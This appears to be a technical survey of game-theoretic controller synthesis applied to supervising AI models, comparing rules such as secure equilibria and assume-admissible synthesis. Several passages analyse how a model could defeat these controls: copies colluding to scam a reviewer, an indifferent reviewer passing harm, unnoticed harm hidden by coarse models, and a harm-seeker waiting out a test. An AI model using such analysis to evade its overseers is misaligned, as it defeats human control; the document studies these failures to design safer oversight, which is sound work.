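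Objectives that are either met or missed can't express every preference. A model might prefer to finish a task sooner, or its preferences might depend on what happened earlier. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues represent preferences with an automaton that reads two plays side by side and accepts if the agent prefers the second. They don't require the preferences to be consistent, so an agent may prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. With such preferences, the cooperative form is PSPACE-complete, but the non-cooperative form is undecidable even with a single agent, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance.

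The proof encodes the undecidable problem of whether some infinite word has the same translation under two rules, each of which turns every letter into a string. In the game, the controller spells out a word letter by letter. At each letter, the agent can let the controller continue or move the play into one of two side branches, one for each rule, where the controller writes out the rest of the translation. The agent's preferences link these branches so that it always prefers some other play exactly when all the texts match. The controller's objective is impossible to satisfy, so it can succeed only if no equilibrium exists, which requires a solution to the problem.

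The construction works because such preferences can compare what the controller would do on two different plays. With objectives that are either met or missed, an automaton can classify each play separately. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues suggest that the problem might become decidable again for *ω-recognizable* preferences, which depend only on which of finitely many classes each play belongs to. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026) gives an exponential-time algorithm for deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player at least a required result, a question close to the cooperative form.

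Even simple costs make the non-cooperative form harder. In *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, each agent tries to reach a target at the lowest total cost, and no move has a negative cost. With one agent, the problem is NP-complete. The original conference version wrongly claimed PSPACE-hardness for this case. With two or more agents under Nash equilibrium, the problem is EXPTIME-hard, and the paper leaves open whether it is decidable. If costs can be negative, it is undecidable.

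Synthesis against a Pareto-optimal environment is also computationally demanding. For plain reachability goals, the non-cooperative problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXPTIME), whereas it is PSPACE-complete for Nash equilibrium.

### Checking a given controller

Rational verification checks an existing controller against rational agents. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues combine the game graph with the controller's finite-state machine, keeping only the moves the controller would make, and then search for an equilibrium whose play violates φ. In the non-cooperative form, the controller passes if no such equilibrium exists. This check is PSPACE-complete for automaton-defined preferences, even though finding a controller that passes is undecidable.

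For reachability objectives, the non-cooperative check is coNP-complete under Nash equilibrium. With a Pareto-optimal environment, the check is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because confirming that a play is Pareto-optimal requires showing that no other play is better.

Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin also check policies that leave some decisions open, for example to an operator. Such a policy represents a possibly infinite set of controllers, all of which must pass the check. The check stays coNP-complete under Nash equilibrium but becomes PSPACE-complete with a Pareto-optimal environment.

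When automata define the preferences, checking an open policy is still PSPACE-complete in the non-cooperative form but undecidable in the cooperative form. A policy that fails the cooperative check permits some controller for which every equilibrium violates the requirement. Looking for such a controller is a non-cooperative synthesis problem.

With a single model and an objective that is either met or missed, the check takes two searches of the combined graph. The first looks for a play that satisfies ψ. If one exists, the second looks for a play that satisfies ψ but violates φ; otherwise, it looks for any play that violates φ. The controller passes if the second search finds nothing.

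A reviewer can repeat this check with several candidate objectives. The controller that always grants full access passes with GF d2 but fails with GF d1. The controller that alternates between restricted and full access passes with both, so it is the safer choice if the reviewer cannot tell which of the two objectives the model has. No controller passes if the model may be indifferent or a harm-seeker.

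## When the model is indifferent, spiteful or one of several

A Nash equilibrium with yes-or-no objectives does not prevent a player whose own result cannot change from ruining another player's. For example, if the controller always grants full access and the indifferent model always works, their strategies are in Nash equilibrium and φ holds. But the model could choose b at the next grant and still meet its objective.

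### Secure equilibria

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński introduced *secure equilibria* to close this gap. Each player first tries to meet its own objective and then, as a secondary aim, tries to make the others fail. In a two-player game, the model therefore ranks the outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

1. The model succeeds and the controller fails.
2. Both succeed.
3. Both fail.
4. The model fails and the controller succeeds.

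The controller ranks the outcomes the same way, with the roles swapped. Two strategies form a secure equilibrium if neither player can reach an outcome it ranks higher by changing only its own strategy. A designer who uses this test wants an arrangement that would hold even if the model were spiteful, but need not believe that it is.

For synthesis, the useful secure equilibria are those in which both players succeed. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, describe them as enforceable contracts and give an equivalent definition. If the controller's objective is φ and the model's is ψ, the two strategies must meet three conditions:

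- Together they produce a play that satisfies φ and ψ.
- The controller's strategy guarantees ψ → φ, whatever the model does.
- The model's strategy guarantees φ → ψ, whatever the controller does.

When both succeed, each would prefer only an outcome where it succeeds and the other fails, and the two implications exclude exactly those outcomes. *Assume-guarantee synthesis*, which Chatterjee and Henzinger proposed for two components and a scheduler, searches for such strategies. The play these strategies produce must satisfy ψ, so the controller cannot meet the conditions by making ψ false, as the robot that parks against a door would.

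In the delegation game, the strategy pair of full access and steady work is secure if the model is a worker. The worker's objective, GF d2, holds on exactly the same plays as φ, so neither player can make the other fail without failing too. The pair is not secure if the model is indifferent, because the model can play b and still meet its objective. If the model is a harm-seeker, the pair is not even a Nash equilibrium.

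No other controller helps with the indifferent model, because guaranteeing ψ → φ then means winning the hostile game. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) uses this fact in a hardness proof. Brice takes a hostile game and changes the second player's objective so that this player wins every play. A secure arrangement in which both players win then exists exactly when the first player had a winning strategy in the original game, since the second player could use any reply that defeated the first and still win. An indifferent model that is also spiteful is therefore as demanding as a hostile one.

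With a single model, non-cooperative rational synthesis already protects the controller against spite, because φ must hold in every best response, including the one a spiteful model would choose. Secure equilibria improve on cooperative rational synthesis, which lacks this protection.

They also protect the model from the controller, which a designer may not want. Suppose the model's objective is GF d1, the controller alternates between restricted and full access after each completed task, and the model always works. The controller guarantees GF d1 → φ, but the model does not guarantee φ → GF d1, because a controller that always granted full access would achieve φ without any restricted task. To make the arrangement secure, assume-guarantee synthesis would have the model refuse full-access work unless it has completed a restricted task since its last full-access task. If the operators can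 ensure that nobody replaces the controller, they can drop this condition.

### More than two players

For several players with objectives φ1, …, φn, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur describe two extensions of assume-guarantee synthesis. Both require strategies that together satisfy every objective. They differ in what each player's strategy must guarantee against all strategies of the others:

- In the weaker version, player i succeeds whenever *all* the others succeed, so the guarantee is (the conjunction of φj for all j ≠ i) → φi.
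- In the stronger version, player i succeeds whenever *any* other player succeeds, so the guarantee is (the disjunction of φj for all j ≠ i) → φi. Strategies that meet this condition form a *doomsday equilibrium*, because one player's failure means that everyone fails.

The two versions coincide for two players, but not for three. Suppose a controller supervises two models, and one of them can make both the controller and the other model fail while succeeding itself. The weaker version allows this, because each victim's guarantee requires only that at least one other player fails when it does, and the other victim has failed. A doomsday equilibrium excludes such an attack, but it requires that a player who is about to fail can retaliate by making all the others fail.

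### Harm that needs an accomplice

*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) studies fair-exchange protocols by combining secure equilibria with *strong equilibria*, in which no coalition gains by changing its members' strategies together. If Alice and Bob want to exchange one item each without anyone else involved, no protocol is safe, because one of them can receive an item and then refuse to send their own. The usual remedy is a trusted third party that can force a cheat to deliver.

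Brice and colleagues show how a third agent's self-interest can protect another agent who doesn't trust it. Alice, Bob and Charlie each have infinitely many items to send to the other two, and each acts as intermediary for exchanges between the others. Charlie could help Alice scam Bob, which means she receives at least one more item from Bob than she sends him and then stops. Bob would respond by ending his exchanges with both of them. Alice would still be satisfied, but Charlie would have scammed nobody and lost a trading partner, so a rational Charlie has no reason to help her.

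They define a *strong secure equilibrium* to capture this. A coalition C has a *harmful deviation* if its members can change their strategies together so that no member does worse than before but some player outside C does worse. A strong secure equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no coalition has a harmful deviation. A change that benefits the players who make it and harms nobody is not a harmful deviation, so a strong secure equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium unless every player already succeeds.

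When every player succeeds, strong secure equilibrium lies strictly between the two forms of assume-guarantee synthesis. In a doomsday equilibrium, if a player outside a deviating coalition fails, every member of the coalition fails too, so no harmful deviation exists. In a strong secure equilibrium, one player cannot fail while all the others succeed, because the others would form a coalition that harmed that player without any of its members failing.

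| Condition | What it excludes | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| assume-guarantee, "all" version | one player fails and all the others succeed | one player ruins two others and succeeds |
| strong secure equilibrium | a coalition makes an outsider fail and no member fails | Charlie helps Alice to scam Bob at her own expense |
| doomsday equilibrium | one player fails and any other succeeds | everyone fails together |

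The assumption that Charlie would not make a sacrifice is the weak point for language models. If Alice and Charlie are copies of one model, and either copy's success satisfies both, Charlie loses nothing by helping. The designer then has to write that shared objective into the game. In that game, the scam is a harmful deviation.

### Trusted agents, untrusted agents and channels

A designer can represent several kinds of participant by choosing their objectives. Brice models a fully untrusted agent as one that always succeeds, so it can join any attack without causing its own failure. A fully trusted agent never joins an attack, because it fails as soon as anyone else does.

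A communication channel has no interests, so Brice and colleagues treat it as a player that nobody can harm and that may help anyone. An unrestricted channel could ruin every protocol by dropping messages. They therefore add a *compliance hypothesis*, for example that the channel can delay a message for any finite time but must eventually deliver it. The channel must have a strategy that satisfies this hypothesis whatever the other players do. Assumptions in ordinary synthesis must meet the same enforceability requirement. In the game, a play that breaks the hypothesis counts as a failure for the channel and a success for everyone else. So even an approach that aims to rely on incentives needs an assumption to constrain an indifferent participant.

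The same distinction matters when one model reviews another. Suppose an action at m2 takes effect only if a second model, the reviewer, passes it, and otherwise play returns to c. The controller always grants full access, the first model always proposes work, and the reviewer passes work and blocks harm. Whether the models can do damage without worsening their own outcomes depends on which are workers, with the objective GF d2, and which are indifferent.

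| First model | Reviewer | Can they cause b at no cost? | Can they stop the work at no cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| worker | worker | no | no |
| worker | indifferent | no, because the first model would fail | yes, the reviewer can block everything |
| indifferent | worker | no, because the reviewer would fail | yes, the first model can idle |
| indifferent | indifferent | yes, together | yes, either of them alone |

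Only the arrangement in the first row is a strong secure equilibrium. But one model with something to lose is enough to deter b, because b needs both models. Each model can stop the work alone, so both need a stake in it. If the reviewer is indifferent, the designer can instead assume that it passes work infinitely often, just as the channel must eventually deliver messages. Either way, the reviewer must recognize harm when the first model proposes it.

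### Finding a strong secure equilibrium

Brice reduces the search to the two-player *deviator game*. One player, Prover, proposes a move at each step. The other, Challenger, either accepts it or makes a different move for the player whose turn it is, who is then recorded as a deviator. If nobody deviates, Prover wins when the play has the required winners and meets any further requirement the designer sets. If somebody deviates, Challenger wins when every deviator does at least as well as promised and some player does worse. Prover has a winning strategy exactly when the required equilibrium exists.

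The deviator game is exponentially large because it contains a copy of the graph for every possible set of deviators. But this set can only grow, so an algorithm can solve the copies one at a time, with a chain of pending copies no longer than the number of players plus one. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete for parity objectives on the graph. It is EXPTIME-complete if each player's objective is given as a separate parity automaton, because the algorithm must first combine these automata with the graph. With a fixed number of players and priorities, both versions take polynomial time.

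### A hostile player among rational ones

Strong secure equilibria treat every player as potentially spiteful. A designer may instead believe that most of the models pursue known objectives but that one is compromised. Kupferman and Shenwald cover this case by adding hostile players to rational synthesis, alongside agents that accept a proposed strategy and agents that do not.

Kupferman and Shenwald observe that a hostile player is equivalent to a rational one whose objective is "φ fails", so adding a hostile player requires no new techniques. In the non-cooperative form, if the hostile player's strategy is fixed and the other agents reach an equilibrium in which φ fails, the hostile player has met its objective and has no reason to change. All the agents are then in equilibrium, and the controller fails the test. A controller that passes must therefore achieve φ against every hostile strategy,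 provided that the other agents respond rationally to that strategy. This is a strong assumption, because it requires the honest agents to predict correctly what the compromised one will do.

Adding a hostile player raises the worst-case complexity of the cooperative form of the problem, but not of the non-cooperative form. For the cooperative form, the algorithm of Kupferman and Shenwald takes time polynomial in the graph, doubly exponential in the agents' formulas, but only exponential in the controller's formula. With a hostile player, the time becomes doubly exponential in the controller's formula too, because the hostile player's objective is the negation of that formula and counts as an agent's formula. No algorithm can avoid this, since a game with only a hostile agent is ordinary synthesis, which is 2EXPTIME-hard even on a graph of fixed size. The non-cooperative form is already doubly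 exponential in every formula without a hostile player.

The designer also has to specify which player is hostile. Suppose the controller can grant full access to either of two models, a worker and a hostile one. If the designer knows which is which, a controller that uses only the worker solves the non-cooperative problem. If the designer doesn't know, no single controller works in both cases, because any model that gets full access might be the hostile one.

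### Passing the test by leaving no rational response

The non-cooperative form requires the controller to succeed against every rational response. If no rational response exists, the controller meets that requirement without achieving anything. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) call this the *temptation of chaos* in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*.

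In their example, the controller never moves and always receives a payoff of 0. The other players each try to maximize their long-run average reward, and the game between these players has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. The controller therefore passes the test "receives more than 1 in every subgame-perfect response", because there are no such responses to check.

A controller with unlimited memory can also create this situation deliberately, even against a single model. In an example from Brice, the model starts at a state a, where it can wait or move on to b. If it waits k steps before moving, the controller then alternates forever between k steps at b and one step at c. Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for each step at b and 0 for every other step. Its average reward is then k/(k + 1), so waiting one step longer is always better. But waiting forever earns 0, so no best response exists.

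Brice labels this a discounted-sum game, in which later rewards count for less, but the argument needs average rewards. Under discounting, events after a long delay hardly affect the total, and the model always has a best response. The example also needs a controller with unlimited memory, because one that can count only up to some limit gives the model no reason to wait beyond that limit.

A controller can do the same in the delegation game if the model's objective is to maximize the long-run share of grants that end in a full-access task, instead of GF d2. The controller first runs a trial, granting restricted access until the model first idles. If the model completed k tasks in the trial, the controller repeats k grants of full access and one of restricted access forever. The best share the model can get is again k/(k + 1), and it gets 0 if the trial never ends, so it has no best response.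 The controller therefore passes every test of the form "this holds in every best response", even the test that the play never visits c, although every play begins there.

This cannot happen with the original yes-or-no objectives, because a turn-based game with such objectives always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. When three or more players move simultaneously, a game may have no Nash equilibrium, even with yes-or-no objectives. Kupferman and Shenwald therefore require that at least one equilibrium exists, and Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur include the same condition in their definition. Kupferman and Shenwald warn that even when an equilibrium exists, agents who repeatedly switch to their best responses may never reach one.

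A test that requires an equilibrium rejects the controller with the trial period, even though a sensible worker would do well under it. Brice instead proposes testing the controller against responses that are as rational as possible. A response is ε-rational if no player could gain more than ε by changing its own strategy (for subgame-perfect responses, this must hold after every history). For each ε at which some ε-rational response exists, the test takes the controller's worst result among all such responses. The controller passes if the best of these worst-case results, approached as ε shrinks, exceeds the required threshold.

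In the game where the controller always receives 0, ε-rational responses exist only if ε is at least 1. The controller receives 0 in all of them, so it no longer passes a test that requires it to receive more than 1. In the delegation game with the trial period, ε-rational responses exist for every ε above 0. If ε is below 1, all of them avoid b and keep completing full-access tasks, because a model that caused harm or stopped working would get a share of 0 when it could get almost 1. The controller therefore achieves φ under the new test and fails the absurd requirement never to visit c.

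A reviewer can also use the smallest workable ε to judge how much the prediction depends on players passing up gains. If ε is close to 0, the players are almost rational in the usual sense. If ε is large compared with their rewards, the test relies on a player ignoring a substantial improvement, and the responses it covers may be poor predictions.

For average rewards and subgame-perfect responses, the repair changes the complexity of checking a controller with finite memory from coNP-complete to P^NP-complete. P^NP is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. The algorithm uses binary search to find the smallest workable ε, which has only polynomially many digits, and calls the solver at each step to check whether a suitable response exists. Brice leaves open whether any algorithm can decide if a passing controller exists, even when its memory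 must be finite.

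## Assuming only that the model avoids dominated strategies

Equilibrium-based rules predict how a model responds to one particular controller, so they require the model to have access to that controller or predict it correctly. *Assume-admissible synthesis* drops this requirement. The designer assumes only that the model plays an admissible (undominated) strategy for its own objective, and looks for a controller that succeeds against every such strategy. Dominance was already used in best-effort synthesis to compare controllers, and here the designer also uses it to predict the model's behavior.

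### The rule and its two conditions

Brenguier and colleagues state the rule for any number of players, where player i has the objective φi. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a solution if every player's strategy meets two conditions:

1. It is admissible for φi.
2. It achieves φi against every combination of admissible strategies of the other players.

If the players use these strategies together, all their objectives hold, because condition 1 ensures that each of them faces only admissible opponents.

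Condition 2 alone would not be enough. In a two-player counterexample, player 1 takes a risky route that depends on player 2 making a sensible move at a certain state. Player 2 can make a bad move there because no admissible strategy of player 1 leads to that state. Each strategy succeeds against every admissible opponent, but they fail when played together.

A designer who builds only the controller can use the one-sided form in Brenguier and colleagues' overview, which asks for an admissible controller that achieves φ against every admissible environment strategy. Here, requiring the controller to be admissible (condition 1) doesn't affect whether a solution exists. Any dominated controller that achieves φ against those strategies (condition 2) is dominated by an admissible one that also meets condition 2.

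The controller cannot make this assumption false, because whether a model's strategy is admissible depends only on the graph and the model's objective ψ. The controller must also achieve φ, not just ψ → φ. It therefore gains nothing by making the model fail, which is what the robot did by parking against the door.

### Solutions that need no joint plan

The set of solutions is *rectangular*, meaning that each player has its own set of suitable strategies and any combination of one strategy from each set is a solution. Most other rules lack this property. In one of the paper's two-player games, both players succeed if they choose a and c, or b and d, but not a and d. Both successful pairs are solutions under assume-guarantee synthesis, so the players have to agree in advance on which pair to use.

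In another example, a device driver requests two tasks from an operating-system scheduler. The scheduler must run task 1 one or three steps after each request, task 2 exactly three steps after each request, and never both at once. The driver must request both tasks infinitely often and never repeat a request before the scheduler grants it. Neither can succeed alone, because the scheduler can refuse every request and the driver can request both tasks all the time.

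One plan for the scheduler and the driver fixes an exact sequence of requests and grants. If either departs from the sequence, the other responds by sabotaging it forever. Brenguier and colleagues show that this plan satisfies joint cooperation, assume-guarantee synthesis and cooperative rational synthesis, and that the scheduler's part of the plan satisfies the usual implication and non-cooperative rational synthesis. But a real scheduler would be useless if it stopped serving a driver because requests came in an unexpected order.

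The assume-admissible rule produces a more sensible scheduler. If both requests arrive together, it runs task 1 immediately and task 2 two steps later. Otherwise it serves each request after three steps. This works with any driver that doesn't repeat pending requests, whatever order it uses.

Similarly, a company that trains a model and a company that writes its controller don't have to agree on a sequence of moves, and either can replace its part with another suitable one. The controller's guarantee also holds if several models coordinate, as long as each still plays an admissible strategy for its own objective.

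### How the rules compare

The table gives the main implications between the rules. One rule implies another if a solution under the first guarantees that a solution exists under the second, although the strategies may differ.

| Rule | What it implies | Rectangular? |
|---|---|---|
| every player wins against hostile opponents | all the rules below | yes |
| assume-admissible | joint cooperation; with two players, also assume-guarantee | yes |
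| doomsday equilibrium | assume-guarantee, "all" version | no |
| assume-guarantee, "all" version | joint cooperation | no |
| joint cooperation | cooperative rational synthesis under Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium | no |
| non-cooperative rational synthesis | the cooperative form with the same equilibrium notion | only with dominant strategies |
| cooperative rational synthesis | none of the rules above it | no |

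In the body of their paper, Brenguier and colleagues write as if the assume-admissible rule implies assume-guarantee synthesis in general, but their appendix proves this only for two players and refutes it for three. Suppose player 1 can either end the game with success for everyone or pass the choice to player 2, who can let only players 1 and 2 succeed or make player 1 fail. Player 3 has no moves. Passing the choice is dominated for player 1, so player 3 succeeds against all admissible strategies. Assume-guarantee synthesis rejects this game because players 1 and 2 could both succeed while player 3 fails.

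With two players, the proof adds a threat to the controller's strategy. If the model makes a move that gives up a certain win or its last chance of success, the controller can then make it fail. If the model never makes such a move and succeeds, its play is consistent with an admissible strategy, so the controller succeeds too. The controller's strategy therefore guarantees ψ → φ. The symmetric argument holds for the model, so the pair of strategies is secure, and the controller's strategy also solves the non-cooperative form of rational synthesis.

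For a controller and a single model, the full two-sided rule is therefore at least as demanding as either of those. It assumes less about the model, so fewer games have a solution.

### Computing a solution

The algorithm uses the position values from best-effort synthesis (1 if winnable, 0 if winnable only with help, −1 if lost). It has four steps:

1. Compute the value of every state for every player.
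2. Forbid each player's moves that lower its own value, because no admissible strategy makes them.
3. Find each player's *help positions*. These are states of value 0 that belong to another player and have at least two successors of value 0 or 1.
4. Solve a hostile game in which the controller must keep its own play consistent with some admissible strategy, and must achieve φ if the other players do the same.

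Step 3 is necessary because a player can preserve its value forever and still play a dominated strategy. Brenguier and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which player 1 owns state s1 and wants to visit s2 infinitely often, while player 2 owns s2 and wants to visit s1 infinitely often. At s1, player 1 can stay, move to s2 or enter s3, a dead end. At s2, player 2 can return to s1 or enter s3. Neither player can win alone, since the other can enter s3.

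Entering s3 lowers player 2's value from 0 to −1, so player 2's only admissible strategy is to return to s1 each time. Player 1 could stay at s1 forever without lowering its value, but this strategy always fails, while moving to s2 succeeds whenever player 2 returns. Player 1 also has no help to wait for, because s2 is not a help position (only one of the two moves there leaves player 1 any chance). An admissible player 1 that keeps a chance of success must therefore visit s2 infinitely often. Both players have solutions: player 1 always moves to s2, and player 2 always returns to s1.

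In general, a play is consistent with some admissible strategy of a player exactly when three conditions hold:

- The player never lowers its own value.
- If the play eventually stays at value 1, the player's objective holds.
- If the play stays at value 0, either the objective holds or the play passes through help positions infinitely often.

The last condition allows failure because the player may have been waiting for a particular move at a help position, and the other player never made it.

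To solve the game in step 4, the algorithm makes three copies of the graph. Play starts in the first copy. If the controller lowers its own value, play moves to the second copy, where the controller has lost. If another player lowers their own value, play moves to the third copy, where the controller no longer has to achieve φ.

The problem is PSPACE-complete for Muller objectives, which specify exactly which sets of states a play may visit infinitely often. The hardness proof uses an indifferent second player to encode a hostile game, as in rational synthesis. Computing the strategies takes exponential time. For Büchi objectives, the game in step 4 becomes a parity game with four priorities, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

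A strategy that wins the game in step 4 may be dominated in the third copy, so Brenguier and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the winning strategies are exactly the solutions. Suppose the model first makes a dominated move, and the controller then plays the delegation game from c with the goal φ. Always granting restricted access keeps passing through m1, a help position for the controller, so it satisfies the condition in step 4. But always granting full access dominates it for φ. The algorithm still correctly decides whether a solution exists. A designer may even prefer the dominated strategy, because it withdraws full access once the model has broken the assumption.

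The analysis of values also assumes that each objective is either met or missed. Muvvala and colleagues show that when players try to reach a goal at the lowest cost, admissible strategies still exist, but memoryless strategies no longer capture all of them.

### Simultaneous moves

A controller may have to set a permission while the model is still writing its action, so neither sees the other's choice. Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues (2017), in *Admissibility in Concurrent Games*, extend the rule to such games, allowing randomized strategies and requiring a player to achieve its objective with probability 1. They prove that admissible strategies always exist.

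When the controller and the model move simultaneously, values are no longer enough to identify undominated strategies. Suppose the controller has two options and the model has three. The controller's first option succeeds against only one of the model's moves, and its second succeeds against that move and one other. Both options pass the value test because they keep success possible without guaranteeing it, but the second dominates the first. This cannot happen at a single step when players take turns, because only one player chooses the next state. Basset and colleagues therefore add a local condition that the choice at each step must also be undominated. They reduce synthesis to a hostile game of imperfect information, in which players cannot see everything that has happened.

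### What the scheduler can expect from its driver

Brenguier and colleagues say, in their informal discussion of the scheduler, that an admissible driver never repeats a pending request and always eventually sends another request. The first claim is correct, because repeating a pending request permanently violates the driver's objective. The second claim contradicts their account of help positions.

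After each grant, a driver could wait for the scheduler to run task 1 once without a request, and only then send its next request. If the scheduler never does this, the driver waits forever and fails. But the scheduler could do so at any time, so the driver can still succeed after every history, and its strategy is admissible. The scheduler's positions are help positions for the driver.

The scheduler's own strategy remains a solution because its specification concerns only requests that arrive. The argument would fail if the scheduler's goal also required it to run tasks infinitely often.

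### The delegation game

The worker's objective, GF d2, has value −1 at b and 0 everywhere else, because the controller can always withhold full access. Choosing b lowers the worker's value, so an admissible worker never does harm.

The model may still idle forever. The controller chooses at c, and both of its choices leave the model a chance, so c is a help position. Take any play that never reaches b, such as one in which the controller always grants full access and the model always idles. Let the model follow its moves in that play as long as the controller does too, and always work once the controller deviates.

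To prove that this strategy is admissible, suppose that a rival dominates it, and let h be a history at which the two first differ. Consider a controller that makes its moves in h and then responds to the worker's next move as follows. If the worker makes the original strategy's move, even if that move is to idle, the controller departs from the play at its next opportunity, unless it already has, and then grants full access forever. If the worker makes any other move, the controller grants only restricted access forever. The original strategy achieves GF d2 against this controller and the rival does not, so the rival doesn't dominate it.

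A worker that would idle against every controller is still dominated by one that always works, so the assumption excludes it. But the assumption allows a worker that starts only after a certain signal, even if the controller never sends that signal.

No controller therefore achieves φ against every admissible worker, because whatever the controller does, some admissible worker idles at every grant and d2 never occurs. The weaker goal χ = "G not-b and GF m2" requires the controller to keep offering full access without harm ever happening. Always granting full access achieves χ against every admissible worker. This controller is also admissible for χ, because no controller can enforce χ and this one keeps it possible until the model does harm. It is therefore a solution in the one-sided sense.

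For a worker, admissibility therefore yields only the first half of the earlier assumption A′, that the model never does harm.

| Model | Objective | Admissible moves at m2 | What the controller can secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| worker | GF d2 | work or idle | χ, by always granting full access |
| sandbox worker | GF d1 | work or idle | χ, by always granting full access |
| indifferent model | always true | all | G not-b, by always granting restricted access |
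| harm-seeker | F b | harm | G not-b, by always granting restricted access |

The indifferent model has no dominated strategies, so the rule gives the same result as treating it as hostile.

For the harm-seeker, m2 has value 1, because the model can choose b there. Working or idling returns the play to c, where the value is 0. Harm is therefore its only admissible move at m2, and one completed full-access task would prove that the model is not a harm-seeker. The test is risky, because a harm-seeker would fail it by doing permanent harm. It is also unreliable, because a harm-seeker that knows it will get more grants loses nothing by waiting. Waiting is dominated only because the controller might never grant full access again.

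### Incentives have to be in the graph

The worker avoids b because it can never return from there. If harm were limited and play returned from b to c, the worker could still complete infinitely many tasks after doing harm, so b would no longer lower its value. Since c is a help position, an admissible worker could then choose b at every grant.

In rational synthesis, the controller could deter this by announcing that it would withdraw full access after the first harm. Under the assume-admissible rule, the announcement has no effect, because the set of admissible strategies doesn't depend on the controller's strategy. The designer has to change the graph instead, for example by adding a mechanism outside the controller that permanently revokes the credentials after harm. Choosing b then makes GF d2 impossible again.

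The same approach can ensure that the work gets done. If the designer deletes the edge from c to m1, the model always gets full access, and a worker can enforce GF d2 by itself. The worker's admissible strategies are then exactly its winning ones, so φ holds. This is an instance of a lemma by Brenguier and colleagues. With two players, the assume-admissible rule has a solution if the model can enforce its objective and some controller guarantees ψ → φ. But deleting the edge also removes the only safe option against a harm-seeker or an indifferent model.

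### A reviewer can weaken the guarantee

Suppose again that an action at m2 takes effect only if a second model, the reviewer, passes it, and that play otherwise returns to c. If the reviewer is a worker, passing harm would lower its value, so any admissible strategy for it blocks harm. Then b never occurs, whatever the first model's objective.

Harm is possible if the first model is a worker and the reviewer is indifferent. Proposing harm no longer lowers the worker's value, because the reviewer might block the proposal and let the work continue. The worker may therefore propose harm and still play an admissible strategy, and the indifferent reviewer may pass the proposal. Without the reviewer, the same worker would have been safe. The result was the opposite under secure equilibria, because a worker would not join a plan that ended in its own failure. Under the assume-admissible rule, the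 guarantee depends on the player that makes the last decision before the harm.

### A coarse graph can hide admissible moves

If a graph contains every move the model can make and every possible result, treating the model as hostile is safe no matter how coarsely the graph groups real situations. The assume-admissible rule needs more care because, as Brenguier and colleagues point out, a strategy can be admissible in the simplified game but not in the original, or the reverse.

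The delegation game is a simplification. Its state b might cover both harms that end the model's access and harms that nobody notices. A worker loses its chance only after the first kind, so unnoticed harm can be admissible in the real game even though b is dominated in the simplified one.

To get a sound result, Brenguier and colleagues use two approximations. The controller may use only moves that certainly preserve its value, while the other players may use any move that might preserve theirs. If the controller wins this approximate game, it also has a solution in the original game. When both kinds of harm are grouped under b, the model's move to b might preserve its value. The method therefore allows that move and no longer certifies that always granting full access is safe.

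Schmuck and Majumdar (2015), in *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis*, apply the rule to a robot in a six-storey building by solving separate games for floors, rooms and small grid cells. When a door closes, the robot can choose another door in the game for the current floor, which gives it a new task inside the room. They prove that if the environment breaks its assumptions, play may get stuck but will not yet have violated the specification. This guarantee doesn't help in the delegation game, because the only move forbidden to an admissible worker at m2 is the harm itself.

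### What the model has to know

To avoid dominated strategies, a model has to know the graph and its own objective, but not the controller's strategy or objective. In the previous analysis of rational synthesis, a worker that wrongly believed it had received its last grant could do harm as a best response. Under the assume-admissible rule, b remains dominated. A worker has a reason to avoid harm if it sees even a small probability of enough future grants, but not if it is certain there will be none.

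For the same reason, the rule may rely on the model *not* knowing the controller's strategy. The sandbox worker avoids b because it might still get restricted access later. If it has read the code of a controller that always grants full access, it knows it will never get restricted access, so it no longer has this reason to avoid b. Rational synthesis therefore rejects this controller, whereas the assume-admissible rule accepts it. If the model might be able to read the controller's code, the alternating controller is again the better choice.

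More shared knowledge can also help. In their overview, Brenguier and colleagues describe the rule as roughly the first round of *iterated elimination*, which repeatedly removes strategies that have become dominated against those the other players have left. If the controller's objective is χ and the model is a worker, three rounds are enough to secure φ:

1. The first round leaves only workers that never do harm.
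2. Always granting full access now achieves χ against every remaining worker. The second round therefore removes every controller that could fail to, and leaves those that grant full access infinitely often unless harm occurs.
3. Against these controllers, always working achieves GF d2, so the third round removes every worker that could fail to complete infinitely many tasks.

If the controller's objective is φ itself, the process stops after the first round. The controller and the model may each be waiting for a signal from the other, and neither strategy is dominated. The designer can therefore secure φ by giving the controller the less demanding objective χ, which requires it to keep granting full access without waiting for results.

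Eliminating dominated strategies over repeated rounds requires much more knowledge than the basic rule. By the third round, the worker has to know the controller's objective and expect the controller to rely on the worker to avoid dominated strategies. For Muller objectives, checking whether every play that survives all rounds of elimination meets a given requirement is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as for the basic rule.

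## Do language models behave as these assumptions require?

Every rule that weakens the environment assumes something about how the model will behave, instead of requiring the system to succeed whatever the model does. The table restates these assumptions as five premises that an experiment could test, and shows how well the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports each.

| Premise | Rules that rely on it | Verdict |
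|---|---|---|
| The model avoids dominated moves. | assume-admissible synthesis | supported for an assigned payoff in small games |
| It responds well to a known opponent. | rational synthesis | supported if it can read the opponent's strategy, mixed if it has to infer it |
| It cooperates when cooperation pays. | rules that use incentives, such as withdrawing access | mixed |
| It has a stable objective. | every rule that gives the model an objective | mixed for an assigned objective, unsupported for one of its own |
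| It stays within the modelled moves. | all rules, including the hostile one | unsupported |

Studies often don't separate whether a model can find the rational move for a payoff it has been given from whether it has a payoff of its own. A worker, an indifferent model and a harm-seeker could all play a card game perfectly if a researcher told them to win chips, so a designer could not infer from perfect play which of the three the controller faces.

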